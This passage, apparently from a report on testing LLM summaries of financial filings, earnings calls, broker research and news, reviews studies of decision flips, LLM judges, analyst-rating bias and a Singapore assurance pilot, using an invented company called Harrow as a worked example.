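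On news summaries, the small judges that Nguyen and colleagues tested had correlations of up to 0.77 with human marks for fluency. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts on 1,600 news summaries marked on the same criteria, and found negative agreement on fluency for both. The most likely explanation is that the first study compared averages for whole systems and the second compared individual summaries. A judge that ranks models correctly may therefore still be a poor guide to whether a particular summary is safe to send to a client.

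Models may also be biased when they judge their own summaries. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own summaries higher scores than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 gave its own lower scores.

### The Chalmers comparison

In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting*, Koraag, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg worked with Getinge, a Swedish maker of medical equipment. They asked finance staff to compare models' commentary with the staff's own. The source was a table of changes in orders or sales by product line and region, which is much simpler than a filing.

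GPT-4o and a system built on the small Llama 3.1 each wrote 20 summaries. Two Getinge staff with experience of financial reporting compared these with the human-written commentaries. They found the language professional, especially GPT-4o's, but the content less reliable. GPT-4o sometimes left out important causes of a change or gave too much space to minor ones, and one reviewer found changes attributed to the wrong region. Both reviewers said a person would have to check the summaries before formal use.

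In one published pair of commentaries, the human version makes six points, including that the product line "Isolation" was down in every region. GPT-4o's version mentions the other five product lines but not Isolation. It also reports that Service grew in the United States, whereas the human version reports growth in all regions. Each of GPT-4o's statements could be true, so a check for accuracy alone might have passed them all.

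The study had only two reviewers and no numerical scores, so it can't show how often these errors occur. Both reviewers also wanted figures in the summaries, but the researchers had told the models not to include any.

### An order for the checks

After the length and focus checks, the next step that takes the least effort is to check the numbers by rule. A program can find each figure in the source, convert the units and recalculate any growth rates or margins. For the Harrow summary, it would find 412 in the table and confirm 8.4% and 15.0% by division. It should also compare the column header with the period in the claim, since context mismatches were the most common error in the 2024 study. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) also scores numerical consistency separately from other facts, such as a company's name.

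An LLM judge can then check the claims one at a time against the relevant passages. It should catch the false claim that Harrow raised its guidance, which contains no number for the program to test. The judge should come from a different company than the model that wrote the summary, and a person should recheck a sample without seeing the judge's answers. Min and colleagues re-examined an earlier set of marked summaries and found that 95% of the human markers' mistakes matched the label a model had suggested.

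Finding omissions takes an expert who knows what the reader will use the summary for. The expert should list the important facts before reading any of the summaries, because a fluent summary can make the selection of facts in it seem natural. A model can suggest additions afterwards, and the same list can be used for every model in the test. The expert should also check for missing qualifications, because leaving one out can change a reader's judgement even when every remaining sentence is true, as *When Summaries Distort Decisions* found with a Lockheed Martin earnings call.

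In daily work, a summary that fails the number check can go straight back for correction, but when models are being compared, every summary should go through all three checks. Otherwise the expert would see only the summaries with correct figures, and would mark the coverage of a model that often gets figures wrong on only its better summaries.

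## Testing whether a summary changes the reader's decision

Every statement in this summary of Harrow's quarter is true: "Revenue grew 8.4% to $412 million. Operating margin held at 15.0%. The company left its guidance unchanged." A lender who read only the summary would probably conclude that the business was steady, but one who also read the note about the licence settlement would conclude that underlying profit had fallen. The summary would get full marks for faithfulness even though it causes a decision flip, meaning that it leads the reader to a different judgement than the full report would.

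A coverage check would catch the omission if an expert had listed the settlement as an important fact. In a flip test, which doesn't require a list, the tester has a reader judge the full document and then, separately, the summary, and compares the two judgements.

### How Lee and colleagues measured flips

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Hoyoung Lee and colleagues ran this test on 300 MD&A sections from 10-Qs and 297 earnings calls. All came from members of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. The plain instruction was to write exactly 20 bullets with one fact in each. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the main set of summaries, which were about 4% as long as the sources.

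Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the readers. Using only the text, each estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish) and anything in between (neutral). Each model read every text three times, and the label with the highest average probability counted as the judgement.

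The flip rate is the share of documents for which that label changes:

flip rate = documents whose most likely label changes / all documents

Total variation distance measures how much probability moves between labels, whether or not the top one changes. It runs from 0 to 1:

total variation distance = ½ × (|change in bearish| + |change in neutral| + |change in bullish|)

Suppose that a reader gives these probabilities for Harrow:

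| Text | Bearish | Neutral | Bullish | Distance from full 10-Q | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 10-Q | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Summary without the settlement | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Summary that mentions it in passing | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Summary that opens with it | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | No |

For the summary without the settlement, the distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15), or 0.35. The summary that mentions the settlement in passing causes a flip even though the reader's view barely changes. The one that opens with the settlement causes no flip but makes the reader far more certain. A tester who reported only the flip rate would miss both facts.

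### The results

To allow for variation between runs, the researchers also measured how often rereading the full source changed the reader's decision. The table shows the average of the two readers' results.

| What the reader received | MD&A: flips | Distance | Earnings calls: flips | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
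| Summaries of separate chunks, joined | 30.1% | 0.133 | 29.8% | 0.138 |
| Summary that asks for context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| Better of two summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

Plain summaries flipped the judgement on about 95 of the 300 MD&As (about 32%), compared with 21 (7%) for rereading. Software that shortens a text by deleting its less informative words did worse, flipping between 41% and 60% of judgements.

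Some of these flips were probably small changes in judgement, since the average distance for plain summaries was fairly small. The study doesn't report how many went all the way from bearish to bullish, a change that would matter far more to an investor than a move from neutral to slightly bullish.

Longer summaries helped only partly. The researchers tried limits from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents. The distance fell as the summaries grew, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

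### Missing caveats

To find what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split each source into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. A headline fact gives a main result, such as Harrow's 15.0% margin. A context fact affects how a reader should interpret a result, as the settlement does. Boilerplate is routine background. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&As but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The earnings calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

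The researchers then took the summaries that had changed the reader's judgement, added some of the missing facts and had the reader judge again. On MD&As, adding context facts restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. The gap was narrower on earnings calls, where context facts restored it in 33% of cases and the other facts in 19% to 27%.

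This is reasonable evidence that missing caveats cause flips, but the labels make it look stronger than it is. The model was instructed to label facts by considering whether a reader would interpret a result differently without them, so the facts labelled "context" were partly selected for being likely to affect the judgement. The study also gives no separate result for restoring missing headline facts, which might have worked just as well. Even with the context restored, 63% of the MD&A flips remained.

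### Differences between summarising models

Four models each summarised the same 597 documents under the plain instruction. Summaries from any two models led to the same judgement 75% of the time on average. The readers' inconsistency explains some of the disagreement, but they changed their judgement on only 6% to 7% of documents when they reread the full source.

Some models also moved judgements towards bearish and others towards bullish. A bank that switched to a new summarising model could therefore tilt many of its summaries the same way without introducing any false statements. The bank could detect this by running the old and new models on the same filings and comparing the direction of the flips.

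### Two remedies

The simpler remedy is a better instruction. Lee and colleagues told the model to keep the comparison, caveat or expectation that gives each figure its meaning, which cut the flip rate on MD&As from 31.5% to 21.2%. The rate on earnings calls fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, too small a drop to rule out chance.

Some of the gain may have come from a different part of the instruction, which tells the summariser that another model will make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the bullets, and asks it to preserve the source's direction. In effect, this told the summariser what the test would measure. The study doesn't separate the effect of this part from that of the request for context. A bank could help its summariser in the same way by naming the decision the reader has to make.

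The more elaborate remedy gives the improved instruction to two summarisers, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent looks for points where their summaries disagree and searches the source for the relevant passages. After at least four such checks, it picks the summary that overstates the source less. It can't edit either summary, because in early trials its edits made the results worse.

In one case, a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management said it couldn't yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system. It also warned that the charges it had taken on older programmes didn't guarantee an end to their problems. GPT's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek's summary kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. The Gemini reader judged the full call and DeepSeek's summary neutral, but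 GPT's summary bullish.

Choosing between two summaries cut the flip rate to 19.5% on MD&As and 19.9% on calls, but neither result was significantly better than using the improved instruction alone. When the researchers picked one of the two summaries at random, the Gemini reader's flip rate was 22.3% on MD&As and 22.2% on calls, compared with 20.3% and 18.5% when the agent chose. Only the difference on calls was significant. Based on the published costs, choosing between two summaries costs about 3.0 cents per MD&A, compared with 2.2 cents for a plain summary, so a bank might still find the second summary and the check worth paying for.

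### The full document as the standard

A flip shows that two judgements differ, but not which is better. Suppose the reader overlooks the settlement in Harrow's full 10-Q and judges the quarter neutral. A summary that opens with the settlement might then make the reader bearish. The test would count this flip against the summary, even though the summary led to the better-informed judgement.

Liu and Liu (2026) found in *Reading Is Not Using* that models do overlook facts in this way. For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, and placed it in the company's filing with increasing amounts of unrelated text around it. In a 2,000-token document, the paragraph raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became too small to distinguish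 from that of inserting neutral text. Yet even at 128,000 tokens, the model could state the paragraph's facts for all twelve companies when asked directly.

They found the same pattern when they removed real disclosures from 20 complete 10-Ks. The model's judgement hardly changed, though it could retrieve the disclosure in all 20 cases. Disclosures continued to affect the judgement of more capable models at longer input lengths, and the effect was still 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens for the largest open model.

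The length of the summaries in the flip study suggests that its MD&As averaged around 10,000 tokens, which is within the range where the effect faded. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but some of the flips may have happened because the reader ignored a fact in the full text and noticed it in the summary.

Liu and Liu also tested ways of preparing the text. Splitting a filing into chunks and summarising each one removed the paragraph's influence at every length, because the summaries left the risk out. Restating the key facts just before the judgement raised the paragraph's influence to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. That is more than twice its effect in the short document, so restating a fact may exaggerate its importance as well as keep it from being overlooked.

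Their method of comparing a document with and without one fact also works without a known correct judgement. A tester could have a model summarise Harrow's 10-Q twice, once with the settlement note and once without it, and give both summaries to the reader. The note is bad news, so the reader should be more bearish after reading the summary of the complete version. If not, either the summary omits the note or the reader ignored it, and a person can tell which by checking the summary.

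Summaries can also be judged by how well they help predict share returns. Lee and colleagues put their summaries into a commercial forecasting product and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of next-quarter returns. With the checked summaries, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full documents and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, so it was about an eighth lower with plain summaries than with the full documents. But the study reports neither the correlations themselves nor a margin of error, and returns for 100 companies over three quarters are very little data for judging a forecasting method.

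The readers also saw each company's name, although their instructions were to ignore any prior knowledge of the company. A model with a fixed judgement of a famous company would give that judgement whatever the summary contained, so the flip rate could be higher for less familiar companies.

### Changes of tone

A summary can keep the facts but sound more cheerful or gloomy than the source. The best-known claim about this in finance comes from Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023). *Bloated Disclosures* reported that ChatGPT's summaries made positive documents more positive and negative ones more negative. Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025 after a co-author could not replicate key results, so the claim no longer has support.

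Outside finance, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of media interviews and Amazon reviews, such as positive or neutral, with that of their summaries. Llama models and GPT-3.5 changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. On product reviews, the models tended to play down positive sentiment. The models are old and the texts are very different from a 10-Q, so these rates may not apply to newer models or financial reports.

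A change of tone isn't always a fault, because the source may be slanted. A summary that matches the tone of an MD&A also keeps management's slant. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2019) found in *Automatic summarization of earnings releases* that managers' own summaries were generally more positive than those produced by software that copied sentences from the release. For one release by the retailer Target, 35% of participants said that management's summary lacked important information about a credit-card breach or the company's struggling Canadian business, compared with 19% for the automatic summary.

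To find out whether tone alone affects a reader, a tester can change a passage's tone and keep its figures. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to rewrite passages from earnings calls in this way, and an LLM judge to confirm that the numbers and structure were unchanged. One of its instructions asks for more emphasis on risks, such as regulatory pressure. The rewriting model could respond by adding new claims as well as making the tone gloomier, and a judge that checks only numbers and structure would miss them. A tester using this method should also check that every claim in the rewritten version appears in the original.

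### Evidence from human readers

Studies of people mostly address slightly different questions. Cardinaels and colleagues gave individual investors an earnings release with either management's summary or an automatic one attached. Those with the automatic summary gave the company a lower valuation and were more confident in it. Both groups also had the release itself, so access to the source doesn't necessarily cancel a summary's effect.

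*Beyond Turing Test* (2024) gave five financial experts and eight students a neutral summary of an earnings call, asked them whether to increase or reduce a holding in the company, then showed them an analysis that took a side. GPT-4's analyses swayed both groups, so a model can persuade a professional, but the sample was tiny and the study did not compare a summary with the full call.

*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) found in a field experiment at company briefings in China that investors with an AI summary of the annual report asked 46% more questions. Their questions were also closer to the summary's topics. Fewer investors would presumably ask about Harrow's settlement if it were missing from such a summary.

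*Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that errors in consensus forecasts and disagreement between forecasters both rose after AI summaries of earnings calls appeared. These are market-wide measures, so they can't show whether a particular summary misled its reader.

The experiment closest to a flip test with people had a more favourable result. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 paper in which participants were randomly assigned either raw earnings-call transcripts or ChatGPT summaries. Summaries suited to the reader's expertise improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for others. Forecast accuracy is a better standard than agreement with the full text, because a summary can help readers forecast better than the full text would. But three of the 2024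 paper's five authors also wrote *Bloated Disclosures*, so the result needs independent replication before a bank relies on it.

A bank could run a flip test on its own analysts. People remember what they have read, so the bank should randomly assign each analyst to read the full filing or the summary. It also has to measure first how often analysts disagree when they read the same filing. Suppose two analysts disagree 30% of the time when both read the full filing, and 45% of the time when one reads only the summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 160 pairs of each kind.

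## Broker research and news as source material

Harrow's filing gives one operating margin for the quarter, but two brokers can publish different forecasts of next year's margin. A summary of their research has to report who holds each view. "Harrow's margin will be 15% next year" is a bad summary even if a broker wrote that, because it presents one analyst's forecast as fact.

Broker research goes out of date faster than a filing, since a broker may replace a price target within weeks. If five news outlets report the same downgrade, a model may present one broker's opinion as a consensus, and a retrieval system that selects five passages may return five versions of the same story. Testers can reduce this problem by grouping articles by event before they list the important facts.

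Few public tests use broker research because investment banks usually restrict their reports to clients. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) uses a paid Yahoo Finance subscription that includes reports from two research firms. A bank can test models on the research it already receives, if its licences allow it.

### Two brokers who disagree

Suppose that Harrow's shares trade at $50 and a model receives three notes from two invented brokers:

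| Broker and date | Rating | Price target | Forecast margin, next year | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, 12 August | Buy | $55 | 15% | Demand for tools is steady |
| Alder, 6 November | Buy | $60, raised from $55 | 15% | The third-quarter margin of 15.0% will last |
| Birch, 7 November | Sell | $41, cut from $48 | 11% | The margin was 10.7% without the licence settlement |

The model might write: "Harrow's operating margin will hold at 15% next year. Analysts have a price target of $55 and see further gains." Both figures appear in the notes, but five checks show what is wrong with the summary:

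| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Who said it? | "Analysts" means Alder alone |
| When? | The summary gives no dates |
| Is it an actual figure or a forecast? | The 15% is a forecast stated as fact |
| Is the target old or new? | Alder replaced $55 with $60 on 6 November |
| Does the disagreement survive? | No, Birch's view is missing |

Averaging the two current targets would not fix the last problem. Alder expects the shares to rise 20% and Birch expects them to fall 18%, but the average target of $50.50 suggests that analysts expect little change.

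A better summary would read, "Harrow reported a third-quarter margin of 15.0%. Alder (6 November) expects 15% again next year, rates the shares a buy and raised its target from $55 to $60. Birch (7 November) excludes a one-off settlement, forecasts 11%, rates the shares a sell and cut its target from $48 to $41." It also explains why the brokers disagree, so the reader can look up the settlement and decide which one is right.

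Claim-by-claim marking can cover most of this if each claim includes its speaker and date. The notes support "Alder forecast a 15% margin on 6 November" but not "the margin will be 15%". The tester still has to add the disagreement to the list of important facts, because a summary of Alder's notes alone could pass every other check.

### Old targets and other people's figures

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, studied 41,640 reports from one global brokerage and found that 37% changed the price target from the previous one, which was typically 27 days old. When the target changed, the median change was 7.5%, and 71% of changes were within 10%. A marker that allowed a 10% error would accept most outdated targets, so price targets need an exact match.

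Models sometimes confuse old figures with current ones. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 long, computer-generated conversations in which investors revise figures such as price targets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the whole conversation, correctly answered 82% of 64 questions about the current value of a revised figure. When it was wrong, it often chose an old figure.

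When the model received only the 27 remarks most similar to the question, its score fell to about 70%. The search usually found the relevant remarks, but they didn't show which figure was current. Cheung and colleagues' system, which stores each figure with a dated history, raised the score to 86.5%. That is only about three questions better than supplying the whole conversation, so the clearest result is that searching for similar wording alone lowers the score. With broker research, a simple precaution is to attach the broker's name and the publication date to every passage given to the model.

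The system also misattributed figures in commercial use, recording those in the AI assistant's replies as the user's own decisions. The developers changed it to store a figure only if the user states or adopts it. The equivalent mistake here would be to report Birch's 11% forecast as Harrow's guidance.

### Following the broker's rating

People also give a model a broker's report and ask for the model's own view of the company. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested whether models simply repeat the broker's rating. They used 8,868 analyst reports averaging about 4,000 tokens. The first sentence of each report gives a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish.

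Each model read three versions of a report: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a different, fake rating in that sentence. The prompt told it to act as an investor and give its own rating. The table's first two result columns show how often the model agreed with the analyst, and the last shows how often it agreed with the fake rating.

| Model | Rating shown | Rating removed | Fake rating shown |
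|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 84.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

The high agreement without a rating is unsurprising, because the analyst argues for the same view in the rest of the report. A model that always answered "bullish" would also have matched 72% of the ratings.

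The fake ratings are better evidence. With the rating removed, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so its own reading could explain a match with the fake rating on at most about 12.6% of them. It matched on 33.5%, which suggests that the fake rating changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. Gemma-7B, a small and old model, matched no more often than its own reading could explain, so a larger or newer model is not necessarily more independent.

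A summary, by contrast, should report the broker's rating whether or not the model would give the same one, and point out any contradiction between the rating and the note's argument. A tester could change Birch's rating from "sell" to "buy" and leave the rest of the note unchanged. A summary that reported the buy rating without mentioning that the note's argument supports selling would mislead the reader.

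Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with later share returns. The analysts were right 33.1% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the rating and 33.6% without it. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words helped many models, and the best reached 37.7%. But 40% of the returns counted as neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten the analysts and all these models. The returns therefore give little reason to prefer the models' independent judgement to the analysts'.

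### Turning reports into data

Researchers and investors also use models to extract the same details from thousands of reports. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list the information sources, topics and analytical methods in broker reports on US companies. They split each report into segments of under 2,000 characters to reduce omissions. Two students then compared 198 segments with the model's lists.

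| Item | Number extracted | Incorrect | Missing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 784 | 10 | 12 | 2.81% |
| Topics | 670 | 48 | 24 | 10.75% |
| Methods | 126 | 6 | 5 | 8.73% |

The researchers used the higher of the two students' error counts for each segment. Much of the error rate for topics comes from disagreement about categories, since one student marked 45 topics as incorrect and the other marked three. In one case, the students disagreed about whether "COVID impact" concerned the company or the wider economy.

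Both students judged the whole output correct for only 73% of segments. That figure matters more to a bank that needs a complete record of each report, because a report contains many segments and an error in any of them makes the record inaccurate.

The check may also have missed some omissions, because the students could see the model's list as they worked. When Xue and colleagues varied the segment length on 200 reports, the average number of sources found in the text fell from 12.2 per report with 1,500-character segments to 8.5 with 2,500-character ones. They think the model skips minor items in longer segments. Some of the extra items from short segments could also be duplicates that the software failed to merge. Either way, testers should use the same segment length for every model they compare.

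The error rates don't cover ratings, price targets or the strength of an analyst's views. Kim and Lim tried to capture those views by having the model Qwen3.5 answer the same ten questions about each report, on subjects such as profit growth, valuation and regulation. Each answer consisted of a score from −3 (strongly unfavourable) to +3 (strongly favourable) and a line of evidence from the report.

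A score of zero means the analyst expresses a neutral view, while a blank means the report doesn't discuss the subject or is unclear. About 65% of the reports didn't discuss dividends and share buybacks, so without the blank option the model would have had to make up a score for most of them.

Kim and Lim hid the company's name and price target before the model read each report. The scores were still fairly good at distinguishing reports that raised the target from those that cut it, at 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also slightly improved predictions of the next change in target, from 0.62 to 0.64 for increases and from 0.58 to 0.61 for cuts. These results show that the scores contain information about analysts' views, but they test accuracy only indirectly, because Kim and Lim did not check the evidence against the reports.

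Their published example, a February 2026 report on Nvidia, appears to contain an error. One question asks whether the analyst expects the next reported earnings to beat the market's forecasts. The model gave the highest score, but its evidence was that earnings already reported had beaten forecasts. It treated a past result as a prediction, the reverse of the error in the Harrow summary, which presented a forecast as fact. As with quotations from filings, the marker has to check that the evidence answers the question.

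### Model-written reports and analysts' reports

Analysts now use AI to prepare research, which may make that research harder to summarise. The data vendor FactSet added an AI tool to its service in December 2023. Xue and colleagues found that reports citing FactSet then used 26% more distinct sources than before, relative to other reports, and contained more conflicting positive and negative signals. The forecasts of analysts who cited FactSet also became less accurate relative to their peers', mainly when the analysts had heavy workloads. The researchers identified these analysts only by their citations of FactSet, so they couldn't tell which ones used the AI tool.

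Haque and colleagues had four AI research agents from 2025 write whole reports on large US companies and compared these with reports by analysts at two firms. The table shows the results for the first firm, with an LLM judge's quality scores.

| Measure | Analysts | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 4 | 2.84 | 2.02 to 2.31 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% to 24.7% |
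| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% to 18.5% |
| Buy and sell calls in the right direction after six months | 53.3% | 61.8% to 76.9% |

The analysts explained their reasoning better than the agents and were more accurate on revenue and most measures of profit. The agents repeated a generic template and sometimes contradicted themselves between sections. In one report, the assumed annual revenue growth was 8% in the text, but the table implied 9.9%.

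The agents' better results on share prices are harder to interpret because hindsight could have helped the agents. The researchers generated the agents' reports after the analysts' reports had appeared, sometimes after the company had announced its results, and relied on the prompt to stop the agents from using later information. The agents are also from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would do.

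The cited sources supported between 53% and 86% of the agents' claims. The analysts' reports often lacked citations, so the researchers had a model search the web for evidence. For the first firm, the model confirmed 76% of claims, couldn't verify 19% and marked 5% as errors, though some of the 5% came from rounding or conflicting sources.

One analyst's report gave the price of Johnson & Johnson's takeover of Momenta as $6 billion, while the announcement put it at $6.5 billion. A summary that repeated the $6 billion would be faithful to the report but would get the price wrong. A bank therefore needs to check important facts about a company against the company's own documents as well as the broker's report.

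### Searching and summarising news

*Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts* (Gupta, Sharma and Zhao, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could find every relevant item in a large collection of financial news. The simplest tasks were to find all articles about a company or all articles since a certain date. Harder tasks combined two conditions, such as a company and a positive or negative tone. The largest collection had 4,010 articles in 128,000 tokens, or about 32 tokens each, roughly the length of a headline.

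On the simplest task, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.99 with 4,000 tokens of news to 0.4 with 128,000. On tasks with two conditions, the models got almost nothing right beyond 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes just listed article numbers in sequence. With the longest input, 42% of its replies on the company-and-tone task failed in this or a similar way.

These models are now old, but the test is worth copying. Half the cases had no matching article, and 10% to 20% of the articles in each collection were near matches. A model also can't get a high F1 score by listing every article.

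*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) compared seven automatic methods of summarising single articles, using 6,370 short BBC articles on general news, not finance. GPT-3.5 Turbo split each summary into facts and checked them against the article. The automatic summaries scored 85% to 90%, while the BBC's own summaries scored 69%.

The BBC's summaries could be accurate despite the low score, because journalists wrote them to appear with the articles and often included information that the articles didn't repeat. A tester who used such a summary as the answer key would penalise a model for leaving out facts it had never received.

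Gilhuly and Shahzad also tested the judge by having it check the facts from each summary against that same summary. A perfect judge would have passed them all, but this one passed 87% to 94%. One of the seven methods copied two sentences from the article word for word, yet scored only 88% for consistency with it. The judge's errors were larger than the differences between the methods, which were at most five points, so the ranking is unreliable. Any bank can run the same check on its own judge without paying for human marking.

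Neither study tests whether a model recognises that several articles report the same event. A tester could supply five articles about Birch's new target and ask how many brokers have cut their targets, where the correct answer is one.

### Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested tools that companies were already using or planned to launch. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, started it in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an outside company had to test each application as a whole, because the software around a model can also cause failures. By the foundation's count, 15 of the 17 applications in the pilot used summarisation.

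QuantPi, a German testing company, ran about 200 test cases on an investment research assistant from the software company Unique, according to Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*. Bank staff use the assistant to ask questions about shares, analyse fact sheets and draft recommendations for clients. Unique supplied about half of the test cases, and QuantPi created the rest by making the questions harder or adding typing errors.

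QuantPi tested the document search separately, partly by measuring how high the first relevant result ranked. For the answers, it checked whether the retrieved text supported each claim and how close each answer was in meaning to a reference answer. Similarity is a weak check for broker research, because "Birch cut its target to $41" would probably score as very similar to "Birch raised its target to $41".

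Unique reports that search quality affected answer quality, and that it changed its search and prompts as a result. It published no scores. In a separate post, Unique acknowledged that the small number of documents limited how far the results applied to other material.

The other tool drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealth clients. It combines a client's data and preferences with the bank's recommendations and market views, and a relationship manager reviews the draft. According to AI Verify Foundation's case study, the consultancy PwC began testing the tool with 20 invented client profiles and two draft emails for each. The bank and PwC then added more profiles, including unusual ones.

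An LLM judge looked for statements that contradicted the source data or had no basis in it. PwC also turned the tool's instructions into a checklist for the judge, and experts graded some of the emails to see whether they agreed with the judge. The checklist included a check for promissory language. This is closely related to the check for forecasts stated as fact, since changing "we expect the shares to rise" to "the shares will rise" makes an opinion sound like a promise.

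PwC also measured consistency by comparing several drafts produced from the same data, but agreement between drafts is weak evidence of accuracy, as in the BNY tests described earlier.

The results for Standard Chartered are confidential, so the pilot gives no public error rate for either tool. The bank estimated that the test took 100 hours of its own time and 520 of PwC's, while using the models cost only a few hundred dollars. Creating realistic clients and turning the bank's requirements into usable checks took considerable effort. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports the organisers' conclusion that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.
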